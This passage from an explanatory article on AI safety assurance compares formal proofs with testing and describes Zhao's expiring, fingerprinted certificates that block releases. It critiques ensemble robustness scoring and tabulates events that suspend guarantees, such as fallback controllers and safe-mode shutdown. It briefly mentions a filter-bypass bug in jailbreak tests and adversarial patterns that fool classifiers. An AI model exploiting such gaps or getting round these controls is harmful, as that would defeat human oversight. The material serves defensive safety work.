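Such a proof covers ordinary program code, not the outputs of a neural network. For the tunnel camera described earlier, a proof could rule out memory errors in the software that reads the video, which would stop an attacker from exploiting such an error with a malicious file to take over the computer, but the classifier could still miss a van covered with a printed pattern.

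In Anthropic's jailbreak tests, a bug let some text through after a filter had triggered. A proof could rule out that bug, because "send nothing after the filter triggers" is an exact rule about code, but it could not show that the filter recognises every harmful answer. Hatfield-Dodds likewise supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. A certificate should therefore state which component each proof covers.

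### Combined certificates that expire

Since proofs and tests cover different parts of a system, several researchers propose combining them. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety case, a structured argument for a system's safety that can draw on both experiments and theory. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) describes a way to keep such an argument up to date automatically.

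In Zhao's system, each test or proof produces a short record in a standard format. One example record contains a model's accuracy under AutoAttack (0.85), the limit on changes to the input, the dataset, and the type of network. Each record also contains a digital fingerprint of the exact model file. If the developer retrains the model, the fingerprint changes and the old record no longer matches. Before each release, a program checks the records against a safety policy and blocks the release if any requirement is not met. For example, the policy might require a jailbreak-resistance score above 0.95.

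The rules for combining results need as much scrutiny as the results. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, a cautious rule would give the pair a score of 0.6. That rule is not cautious enough if the scores are the shares of images on which each model resists attack, because the two may both resist on only 40% of images. On the rest, an attacker could mislead at least one model and produce a tie or a wrong answer.

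Researchers have proposed several events that should end or suspend a guarantee:

| Event | Proposed response | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer materially updates the system, or its conditions of use change | Repeat the sampling against the same δ | Levy and Perl |
| The developer changes the model file | Produce new records before release | Zhao |
| Conditions move outside the tested range during use | Switch to a safe fallback, such as a minimum-risk manoeuvre in a car | Levy and Perl |
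| Observations no longer match the world model | Switch to a more cautious backup system | Ammann |
| A fixed period ends | Shut down or enter a safe mode unless the system passes verification again | Dalrymple and colleagues |

The last response is stricter than an ordinary expiry date, because the system stops by default. It also makes the proof easier, since the proof has to cover only the time until the period ends. Ammann describes a design that shortens this time further, in which an advanced AI controls the system while a simpler, more cautious program stands by. The verifier then has to show only that the simpler program could still bring the system back to safety over the next few steps.

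Monitoring can be useful even when a guarantee is real, because a proof depends on its assumptions and a monitor can detect when one of them stops being true. The commenter who dismissed overapproximations takes too strict a view in arguing that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

None of the events in the table covers the discovery of a new attack on a system that has not changed. A regulator could fill this gap by requiring a permanent bounty for anyone who defeats a certified safeguard. Once an independent tester had reproduced the attack, the regulator would suspend the claims that the attack disproved. A new jailbreak would disprove a claim that the chatbot's safeguards resist attack, but a proof that its software sends nothing after a filter triggers would remain valid.
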